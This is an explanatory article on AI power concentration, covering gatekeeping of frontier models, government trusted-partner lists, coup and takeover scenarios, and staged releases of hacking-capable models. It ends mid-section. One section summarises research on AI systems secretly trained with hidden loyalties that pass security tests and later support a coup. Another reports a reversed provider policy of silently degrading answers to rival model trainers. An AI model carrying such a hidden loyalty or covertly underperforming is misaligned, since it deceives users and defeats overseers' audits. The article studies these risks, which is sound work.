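# AI power concentration: how a few firms and allied governments could control access, prices and speech

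## The scenario and the conditions it depends on

AI power concentration happens when a few people or organizations gain control of advanced artificial intelligence. Writers use the term for anything from a chip maker's market share to the overthrow of a government. In one version, which is close to how the industry already works, a handful of companies build the strongest AI systems, and some governments have legal power over those companies or share their interests. Together, these companies and governments decide who may use the systems, on what terms, and what the systems will output.

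The scenario concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models about as capable as the best that exist at the time. People use them to write software, search through documents, draft reports and plan experiments, so whoever controls access to them has some influence over who can do that work well. This became a real political issue in 2026, when the US government began to influence who received new models and fought the AI company Anthropic in court.

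### How AI reaches its users

AI models reach users through a chain of businesses. In *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, Gambacorta and Shreeti, two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, count five layers: hardware, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. The hardware consists of specialised chips that can carry out thousands of calculations at once. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google fill data centres with these chips and rent out time on them. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use the rented chips to train foundation models, which can serve many purposes, on huge collections of text, images and sound. Applications such as chatbots, coding assistants and banks' forecasting tools are built on these models.

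Suppose a lawyer asks a contract-checking program whether a clause is enforceable. The program sends her question over the internet to an AI developer, whose model usually runs on rented computers in a cloud company's data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI get almost all of their computing power from cloud providers. A chokepoint is a link in a chain like this one that many depend on and few control. A gatekeeper is a firm or state that can decide who gets something that others need and cannot easily replace.

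The lawyer has hosted access to the model she relies on, which means that it runs on the provider's computers and she never has a copy. The provider can decide whether to answer each question she sends. It can also close her account, put her requests in a slower queue, charge more, retrain the model, or place a filter between the model and her screen. She sees only the answers and may be unable to tell whether the model behind them has changed.

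Providers write these powers into their contracts. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) lets the company change, suspend or end the service, or one customer's access to it, "at any time without notice", though the company says it will try to give reasonable warning when it withdraws a product. It may also lower capacity limits. Consumers have firmer protection on price, since Anthropic will not raise a subscription fee during a paid term and gives at least 30 days' notice of an increase. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also lets it throttle customers it suspects of breaking the rules, and the company's real-time safeguards block some outputs.

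Business customers get somewhat more protection. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business contract lists the grounds on which it may suspend service: a legal requirement, a breach of the agreement or of OpenAI's policies, a security emergency, or unpaid fees. New list prices take effect fourteen days after OpenAI posts them. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI must notify the customer, who may then end the contract. Customers gain little from this right if they have no better alternative.

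Providers can also cut off access abruptly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* describes how all 60 employees at a company called Belo lost access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic's email cited a usage policy violation without identifying the rule, and offered an online form as the only point of contact. Judging by the article, this was routine enforcement, but a provider could cut off access for political purposes just as effectively.

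Developers have less control over who can use a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone with suitable computers can copy, run and retrain such an open-weight model without the developer's permission. For example, no provider can switch off a good open-weight model that a newspaper runs on its own machines. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall the copies afterwards and that licence terms do little to control their use. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet users allegedly put its models to Chinese military purposes.

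That independence is limited because many developers of open-weight models keep the training data or the full code to themselves, which is why Özcan and colleagues distinguish these models from open-source software. Users can modify such a model but cannot rebuild it, and they depend on the developer to publish the next version. Large models also need more computing power than most people own. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points out that ordinary users download the weights from a hosting site such as Hugging Face or run them on a cloud company's servers, and that a US ban can reach both. Publishing the weights therefore reduces the developer's control more than the state's.

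### Access, price and permitted speech

A gatekeeper to hosted models can control access, price and permitted speech. Access means who may use a model and how soon. Price means what they pay and how much use they get for it. Permitted speech means which subjects the model will discuss and which answers it will give. An invented case shows how these three controls might work together.

A newspaper, a start-up and a university laboratory in one country rely on the same hosted model. The newspaper's reporters use it to sift government spending records, the start-up sells contract-checking software that runs on it, and the laboratory uses it to look for security flaws in hospital equipment.

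The developer finishes a much stronger model. Officials worried about cyberattacks agree with the developer on a list of organisations that may use it first. Large banks and defence contractors are on the list. The start-up is not, and a bigger rival that is on the list begins to win its customers. The laboratory applies for a place and hears nothing for five months. The newspaper still uses the old model, while the ministry it is investigating uses the new one.

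Then the developer opens the new model to everyone. Computing power is scarce, so the developer sets a high price and demands a minimum yearly commitment, but organisations on the original list keep a discount. Checking a contract now costs the start-up more than its customers pay for the service. The laboratory's grant covers six weeks of use. The newspaper buys access for two of its forty reporters.

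In the spring the newspaper publishes a story from leaked documents. An official calls the developer to complain, and the developer adjusts a filter so that the model no longer analyses anything that looks like stolen government property. The newspaper's search tool stops working on half the paper's files. The start-up's software stops accepting defence contracts as input. The laboratory can't ask the model about equipment manuals that hackers once posted online.

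Every step had a respectable reason, and nobody passed a law. None of the three organisations could prove that anyone had targeted it, yet those close to the government benefited each time.

AI providers already sort their customers to some degree, so two customers can ask the same company the same question and get different treatment. Anthropic lets users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for access with adjusted safeguards, and it may write different use restrictions into contracts with certain government customers. Such programmes can widen access as well as narrow it, since the alternative may be to block a dangerous subject for everyone.

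### Four conditions

The gatekeepers in the invented case could have failed at several points. Four conditions must all hold at once for their control to become a lasting danger.

1. Users have no adequate substitute. If the newspaper could move to a rival developer, or download an open-weight model that did the job as well, it would lose a few days and little else.
2. Gatekeepers can apply their control selectively. A filter that hampers ministries and newspapers alike gives neither an advantage, and it turns powerful customers into opponents of the filter.
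3. A state can compel or reward the firms that hold the control. Compulsion may take the form of an order or a threat, and the reward may be a contract or lighter regulation. The exposure is large enough to trouble investors: Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, identified the problem as the government's ability to shut the company down.
4. Courts, legislatures, rivals and the press fail to correct the abuse. A judge might block the order, a legislature might demand to see the list, or a competitor might take in the customers whom the first developer turned away.

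Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task. Last year's model may be good enough for sorting invoices but nearly useless for defending a hospital network against attackers who have this year's model. Correction can also be partial. If a court rules for the start-up after two years, it upholds the law, but the start-up may have closed by then.

Since all four conditions must hold, the full scenario can be no more probable than the least probable of them. But multiplying separate guesses for each would be a mistake, because the conditions affect one another. A state that can compel developers can probably also compel the hosting sites and cloud companies through which most people get open-weight models, which would remove the substitutes. Newspapers that do their own research with hosted models are less able to expose the firms that host them. One condition can also make another less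 likely. A government that applies pressure too openly may drive customers to foreign or open-weight models, creating substitutes that weaken its control.

The scenario could also occur in part. Without government involvement, private firms could still control access and ruin a start-up, but their decisions would lack the force of law. Most disagreements about AI power concentration are about which of these conditions hold. An economist who expects cheap rivals to appear denies that users lack substitutes, while a lawyer who trusts the courts may accept that users lack substitutes but deny that abuse would go uncorrected.

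### Monopoly, coups and AI beyond human control

The gatekeeping scenario does not require a monopoly. Four developers could compete fiercely on price and still impose the same restriction if one government pressured them all. An ordinary monopolist restricts supply to raise its profits and will usually sell to anyone who pays, but a gatekeeper may have other aims and might serve a favoured customer at a loss. Competition law, the usual remedy for monopoly, would therefore address only part of the problem.

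A coup carried out with AI is a different danger from gatekeeping, in which nobody seizes power and officials and executives who already hold their posts use contracts, lists and telephone calls. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes three ways in which AI could hand political power to a few people. In a power grab, someone uses AI to seize an institution, for instance by training military systems to obey one leader instead of the law. Economic forces could make a company or country so rich that it bypasses existing institutions. The third, which the analysis calls epistemic interference, would erode most people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interests. But 80,000 Hours also argues that the three dynamics reinforce one another, which would mean that control over wealth and information could make a coup easier.

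In both cases people remain in charge of the AI systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition. The gatekeeping scenario assumes systems that do what their operators want, and the worry is who those operators are and whom they answer to. However, 80,000 Hours expects many scenarios to mix human and AI concentration of power, and does not think it obvious that one is much worse than the other.

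### When concentration becomes extreme

Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines the extreme case by three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe. That actor or group must use the power to "severely disempower a majority of people". The disempowerment must also become structurally entrenched, creating "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

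By this standard, the harm to the newspaper, the start-up and the laboratory is much milder, because most citizens of their country have lost no political power and a new government could cancel the list. But some of the mechanisms are the same. Stead and Hobbs name the seizure of control over AI systems "using policy, force or coercion" as one source of unequal access to AI, and a society's dependence on AI once the alternatives have disappeared as one source of entrenchment. They treat the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning of how such risks will arise. 80,000 Hours imagines a later stage in which people with connections to a government council or the main AI companies have the most advanced tools, while most citizens have only limited consumer versions.

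Getting from the mild case to the extreme one requires a further argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The paper also does not treat the wide spread of powerful AI as automatically safe, because it may not be possible to monitor and govern capabilities once they have spread. Both those who predict the extreme case and those who dismiss it should offer evidence about whether the few firms that make frontier models will abuse their position and whether courts and regulators would act in time. Counting the firms or listing the institutions does not settle either question.

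### Four views of the problem

People who agree on how the AI industry works still disagree about what to fear. Some fear the gatekeepers. 80,000 Hours, for example, ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems and favours sharing the best capabilities widely whenever that is safe. Others think developers must restrict access for safety, because risks spread "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released", as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it. Defenders of state authority think elected governments must have the last word over a technology with military uses, since voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. The least worried expect competition to solve the problem as rivals and open-weight models give users alternatives. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*,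 from the British government's AI Security Institute, credits open-weight systems with decreasing market concentration but warns that they carry risks of their own.

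## The case that gatekeepers are the danger

People who see the gatekeepers as the main danger come from different fields and do not all fear the same gatekeeper. Some technologists worry that a few firms will decide who may do research. Some lawyers worry about an alliance between those firms and the White House. Researchers who study the long-run effects of AI worry that a handful of people could gain power that nobody can take back. All of them believe that whoever controls access to the best AI systems gains power over everyone else, however good their intentions.

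### A frontier that requires permission

In July 2026 Andy Konwinski warned in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that AI was moving towards a "permissioned frontier", where people can work on the most advanced systems only if a few private companies let them. Konwinski co-founded the data company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity. Businesses like these tend to do better when good models are cheap and open, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome.

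He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and he understands why others want to restrict it. But he thinks the debate about misuse has crowded out a debate about who gets to take part. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars. Universities produced many of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, but their researchers can hardly get access to the resulting systems. A scientist who wants to work at the frontier increasingly has to join one of a few secretive companies, and that company decides what research to allow.

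Shortly before Konwinski wrote, researchers had criticised Anthropic for a policy that could silently worsen its model's answers to people who seemed to be training a rival model. Anthropic reversed the policy, but that did not satisfy him. "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make," he wrote. He thinks many of the people who run the leading companies are thoughtful and serious, but he does not want society to depend on their good intentions.

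His main evidence is the history of the internet. Telephone and computer companies had good reason to turn it into a closed system of their own. In his account, it stayed open because of choices that individuals made. Vint Cerf helped develop the protocols that let separate networks exchange data, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. Entrepreneurs could then start businesses without a network owner's permission. Cloud computing, the modern software industry and the training data for today's AI models grew out of that openness.

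The analogy supports only part of Konwinski's case. A protocol is a set of rules that costs almost nothing to copy, while every new frontier model costs billions to train and needs expensive chips to run, so someone has to pay for each new open model. Open protocols also did not prevent concentration for long, since the cloud companies that grew on the open internet are now chokepoints in the AI supply chain. But the US government paid for much of the early internet, which is a precedent for the public money he wants.

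He would spend that money on a "research commons". It would bring together scientists from universities and industry and give them frontier-scale computing power, access to the best models and the staff to run large experiments. Philanthropists and willing companies would contribute too. Konwinski expects the commons to have less money than the largest AI companies, and he hopes this will push its researchers towards new model designs and safety methods that the companies overlook. The day before he published the essay, he attended a meeting called Open Frontier, where academic and industry researchers resolved to build the commons.

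Konwinski also claims that wider participation would make AI safer because more people would look for mistakes. He points to medicine and aviation, which improved as talented people challenged accepted ideas and corrected errors. But both fields also have strict regulators, and nobody may sell a new drug or fly passengers without approval. Their history is a good argument for letting outsiders inspect a dangerous technology, but much weaker evidence about how many people should be able to use it.

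Other critics think the argument over openness is too easy on the industry. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) argues that two seemingly contradictory letters from the AI industry point towards the same future.

### When officials and firms both gain

Konwinski describes private companies as the gatekeepers and government mainly as a source of funds. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a June 2026 essay in the US law and policy journal Just Security, gives government a much larger role.

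The essay builds on an idea from two political scientists, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers benefit from connecting where everyone else already is. Banks around the world, for example, arrange international payments through a single messaging network called SWIFT. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it. It can also cut off its opponents, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. In 2012, under pressure from the United States, the European Union required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to trade with other countries.

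A Chokepoint State is a government that organises itself around controlling such hubs and uses them to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. Just Security considers this a hallmark of the second Trump administration, although earlier governments used the same techniques, for instance to limit exports of advanced chips. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, applies this method to AI models. Under the order, developers may choose to show the government certain new models and then agree with it on "trusted partners", the organisations that will receive those models early.

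The administration could not lawfully have made this compulsory without authority from Congress, and the order cites none. The administration therefore needs the companies to cooperate, and Just Security argues that the leading ones have good reasons to do so. They have invested billions of dollars in AI and want protection from anything that threatens their lead. The order tells federal agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group, so the companies help write their own rules. Government approval also makes them look responsible. Companies with friends in the White House may do better under vague rules, which officials can interpret in their favour, than under a detailed law.

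Smaller companies lack that influence. The order gave no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Within a day, the law firm A&O Shearman had pointed this out and urged companies to approach the relevant agencies and position themselves for selection. Just Security read this advice as a sign that the lawyers had recognised a patronage relationship.

If this account is right, the government hardly needs to coerce the largest companies, because both sides benefit from the arrangement. A start-up that never became a trusted partner might also struggle to find a formal decision to challenge in court.

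But the evidence about the companies' motives is thin. Just Security infers them from what the companies stood to gain and from their muted reaction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a brief endorsement, and another OpenAI executive said that the company wanted mandatory evaluations because no single lab should decide alone. A company might say this whether it hoped to keep rivals out or sincerely wanted oversight. The essay was also published the same month as the order, before anyone could know how officials would use it, and Just Security acknowledged that the order might come to nothing.

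### How control could become permanent

A new president could scrap a list of trusted partners, but researchers who study the long-run effects of AI worry about forms of control that no election could reverse.

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) starts from the idea that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals who drive. Software developers already rely on AI to find and fix security flaws before attackers exploit them. Cotra expects every country's military to come to depend entirely on AI in the same way.

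This dependence becomes dangerous if one company pulls far ahead. For the last couple of years Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another, and their products are fairly interchangeable. But if AI takes over AI research, a lead of a few months could become enormous. If research sped up twentyfold, a three-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Rival systems might be useless against the leader's AI, and the government would have to buy protection from the company it needed protection against. "We might be forced to rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude," Cotra writes, referring to Anthropic's model. The company could secretly train the government's systems to obey the company's chief executive. It could also keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons.

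*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could turn this kind of advantage into political control. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems could replace these people. A head of state could push for military robots that put his commands above the law. The head of an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty and have them build the same loyalty into their successors. Robots with that loyalty might pass every security test and still carry out a coup after the army deployed them. Senior officials or executives could also keep exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

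Exclusive access of this kind is an extreme version of the trusted-partner list. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to share their best systems with several independent groups, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. They also call for rules against misuse and audits for hidden loyalties. Their paper is about control of a single country, but in a shorter post they add that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup first in the United States, or in whichever country leads in AI.

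Power could also become concentrated while democratic institutions appear to work normally. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups paper, described how this might look in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, and the candidate who promises the nicest benefits wins. Voters accept this because they are getting rich, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. Voters may have lost much of their leverage by then. 80,000 Hours notes that governments now have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and content, because they then work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies provided most of the tax revenue, governments would lose much of that incentive.

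*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if no one sought power. Firms and governments would replace people with cheaper or better machines because those that refused would fall behind their competitors. Companies would then use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture in favour of more replacement. In that case no single gatekeeper would be to blame, and removing one would not help much.

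### Who would end up in control

Torges (November 2026) tried to quantify these dangers in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, written for Forethought, the research organisation that also published the coups paper. He estimated a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. By control he means that the group can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it.

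The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives by the end of the century. The second is that researchers solve the alignment problem in time, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who sees a 50% chance that both hold would halve the figure to about 11.5%, then add whatever risk they see if either fails.

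Torges considers the leaders of the most advanced autocracy, the most advanced democracy and the frontier AI companies, acting alone or in coalitions. One of the two largest risks in his analysis is that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, which he puts at 2–10%. Its leader might steal model weights, sabotage competitors, spend heavily on development or adopt AI faster, especially in the military. Autocracies are behind in most respects today, and the democracies could respond with export controls, better security or more investment. The other large risk is that a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. He also considers a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states, which he says earlier work did not cover.

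Routes through the leader of an AI company contribute only about 8 of the 23 percentage points. Torges's main reason is that the company's home government could notice the growing threat and stop it. Heads of government don't face this obstacle, which is why most of the risk involves them. An autocrat in particular already faces few checks, controls the military and could take over his country's AI systems fairly easily. A LessWrong essay, *the easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, likewise argues that the US President and the Chinese General Secretary have the easiest means of seizing lasting power. They are also the obvious targets for anyone else who seeks power through persuasion or subversion.

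Torges set a range for each route by combining his gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. He then added up the midpoints, which makes sense because only one group can end up in control of the future. But the ranges are wide. The autocracy route, for example, adds 6 points to the total, but its range runs from 2 to 10. Torges says that the total could reasonably be a few points lower, and that less likely routes might raise it to around 25%.

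Almost every route also depends on Torges's guess that there is about a 70% chance a country could achieve a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that it could overpower all its rivals. If the right figure were 35%, most of the routes would presumably become about half as likely. The 23% covers only deliberate seizures of power, not the gradual loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

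### How experts rank the danger

Torges's figures are one person's judgement. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 international experts to compare 24 risks from AI (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers.

Experts rated how severe the risks within their expertise would be over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. Power centralisation came fourth with an average of 3.47, just behind dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks, which all scored 3.49.

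The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from power centralisation at 18% if organisations and governments carried on as they were, with a margin of error from about 12% to 25%. They put it at 11% if practical, cost-effective precautions were taken. They expected the same precautions to cut the risk from competition between developers more sharply, from about 17% to 7%. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

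Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Its share was almost twice the 12.5% each risk would have received if choices had been spread evenly, though about three-quarters of the experts did not choose it.

These results show that many specialists take the danger about as seriously as AI-assisted weapons. They do not show how likely it is, because Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief rather than real-world frequencies. The study also defines power centralisation broadly. The definition covers unequal wealth as well as political power and does not specify who gains power, so an expert who feared rich companies and one who feared an authoritarian president could give the same answer. Because losses of $100 billion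 count as a catastrophe, some experts may have been thinking of economic harm that would leave democracy intact.

### Whom to restrain

People who disagree about which gatekeeper to fear give conflicting advice. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively prefers a government to a private company to lead the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Corporate boards were not designed or tested to govern political power, and a chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it. Yet a government project would put the technology closer to heads of government, who account for most of the risk in Torges's estimate. A commenter on Cotra's post thought the government would probably nationalise AI companies, at least partly, before one of them overpowered it. The executive branch would then control model releases and largely set the models' goals.

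Measures against companies could therefore strengthen the state. A law requiring a licence to train frontier models, for example, would restrain the companies but also give officials a new way to reward friends and punish critics. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that badly executed plans could backfire, and for now it advises most people to keep the problem in mind rather than work on it directly.

Those who fear the gatekeepers can reply that their proposals mostly spread access instead of handing control to officials. Cotra suggests that companies should have to sell any model they use internally, and should train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Konwinski wants a new institution, a commons, outside the companies, and Davidson and colleagues want several suppliers. None of these proposals needs an official to decide which customers can use a model. But Cotra says a third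 party would have to verify compliance with her rules, and that third party would need real power over the companies. Konwinski's commons would depend partly on public money, which a hostile government could withdraw.

Just Security argues that a scheme like the executive order can strengthen the White House and favoured companies at the same time, and so rejects the choice between state and market. Torges's analysis gives this view some support, since he identifies an alliance between a democratic leader and an AI company as one of the two largest risks. In that case, weakening either partner would help only if the other could not take over its role.

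Seizing a country may also be harder than proponents of the long-run argument assume. Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that AI systems acting on their own are unlikely to overthrow governments by military force. An AI company would have to overcome the same armed forces. 80,000 Hours itself notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but it responds that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene, and that AI could make this easier. A president, unlike a company or a rogue AI system, would also start with legal authority over the army.

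Much of the long-run argument also depends on AI progress becoming so fast that one developer leaves the rest behind. 80,000 Hours accepts that this may never happen, or that progress may slow again and let competitors catch up. It adds that almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration, including most powerful people, who could lose out to a rival. Konwinski's complaint and the Chokepoint State thesis would still apply if no developer pulled ahead, because they concern companies and officials who already control access. But they would then be criticisms of an unfair and poorly supervised industry, and the claim that a few people could rule permanently would need other support.

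Cotra acknowledges that wider access carries risks. Keeping several companies at the same level would make it harder to seize power, but a tighter race would leave each of them less time to make its systems safe. If companies had to sell every model they used internally, they would also have to sell the ones most useful for cyberattacks or weapons design.

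## The case for restricting access to the strongest models

People who want restrictions start from Cotra's concession that wider access would put the best tools for hacking and weapons design on sale. They agree that somebody has to decide who gets the strongest models first, but disagree about who should decide. AI companies have mostly made that decision themselves, and say they are giving defenders time to prepare. Others think governments should make decisions about public security, because nobody elected the companies' executives.

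### Why attackers may benefit first

Companies have withheld models mainly because they could be used for hacking. Most software contains mistakes, and some of these, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider crash a computer or take control of it. An AI model that finds vulnerabilities can help both attackers and the software's owner, who can use it to find the same mistakes and fix them with a patch. But an attacker can strike as soon as a method works, while the owner has to write the patch, test it and get everyone who uses the software to install it.

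Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the delay in fixing software flaws "patch lag". It can last for years or even decades in power and water systems, which often can't stop running for an update or depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. The delay is shorter for browsers such as Chrome, which update often. An engineered virus poses a similar problem, because it would spread while researchers were still looking for a treatment. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could help a group like that cause far more harm.

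Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a technology should spread widely if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Governments have long tried to keep the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons away from terrorists. The researchers want to do the same with AI, by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from thieves and encouraging companies to detect and block malicious use.

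This non-proliferation argument works better for chips than for models. Chips are physical objects that come from a few factories, while anyone can copy a model's weights once they leak. The first release is especially important because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The argument supports keeping AI only from terrorists and small hostile states, but companies have kept some models from nearly everyone. They say they can't yet tell harmful uses from harmless ones reliably enough, so they restrict who can use the models instead. Anthropic said in May 2026 that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like its latest.

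### Project Glasswing

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to selected users first and to more people later. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Within weeks the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, where automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it.

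Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners that would get the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received it. They were to search their own systems and widely used open-source code for security flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

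By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

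Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos estimated that 6,202 of the flaws it found were serious. Security firms and Anthropic's own staff checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that about 91% were real and 62% were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the software, who had patched 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) cites a count of 97 patches for 1,596 reports across flaws of every severity.

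Anthropic said the numbers were low partly because many reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Many maintainers were also overworked, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that scanned their own code with one of Anthropic's publicly available models patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

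These figures make it hard to judge how much the head start helped. Mythos found real flaws, and every patch that users installed before attackers had a similar model was a gain. However, known flaws remain open to attack until they are fixed. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the benefit depended on how many patches users would install in that time.

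### OpenAI's larger circle

OpenAI took a different approach with Daybreak, which it launched in May 2026. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes three levels of access. Anyone could use the ordinary GPT-5.5. Verified security workers could use a version that refused fewer of their requests, for example when they analysed malicious software. A third model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for specialists whom an organisation had authorised to test its systems by attacking them, with stricter identity checks and closer monitoring.

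OpenAI presented this as a principle, saying of an earlier part of the programme that it was neither practical nor right to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* reports that the company also opposed limiting such tools to a small group of approved partners. But OpenAI still decided who counted as a legitimate defender. It also had a commercial reason to criticise such limits, because it was competing with Anthropic for the same customers.

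OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) focused more on repairs. Its scanning tool had covered more than 30,000 codebases by June. People had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and OpenAI's automated checks counted more than 500,000 fixes. These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI gave no breakdown by severity and customers were often repairing their own software. OpenAI also paid security researchers to check findings and prepare patches before they reached volunteer maintainers. In that project's first week, the security firm Trail of Bits submitted 64 proposed code changes and filed 51 reports across 19 open-source projects, as it described in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

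By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval to use Daybreak. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for organisations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. These organisations often have few staff to protect old and complicated systems, and the early lists of large technology companies had mostly left them out.

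### Publishing weights with less hacking skill

Neither company's method works for an open-weight model, because the developer can't check who downloads it. The Chinese company Moonshot instead tried to make the model itself less dangerous. It trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October 2026, without hacking material because it planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The company did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026).

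According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that its model got better at hacking with more training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the skill to security material in its general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

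Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. A version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

The released model therefore failed about twice as often, but it still succeeded four times out of five. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, succeeded only 33.3% of the time, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Ordinary training progress had added far more hacking ability than the removal took away. Users can also retrain an open-weight model, so a determined attacker might restore some of the missing skill.

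Removing data may still be better than relying on the model to refuse. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when the US and British governments tested it. Moonshot also argued that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, so its release gave attackers little they couldn't already get. That reasoning would let Moonshot publish stronger weights sooner if closed developers released stronger models sooner.

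Another Chinese company, Z.ai, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A delay this short gives the developer time to find problems, but it does little to help a power company that needs months to update its systems.

### Commercial motives and the people left out

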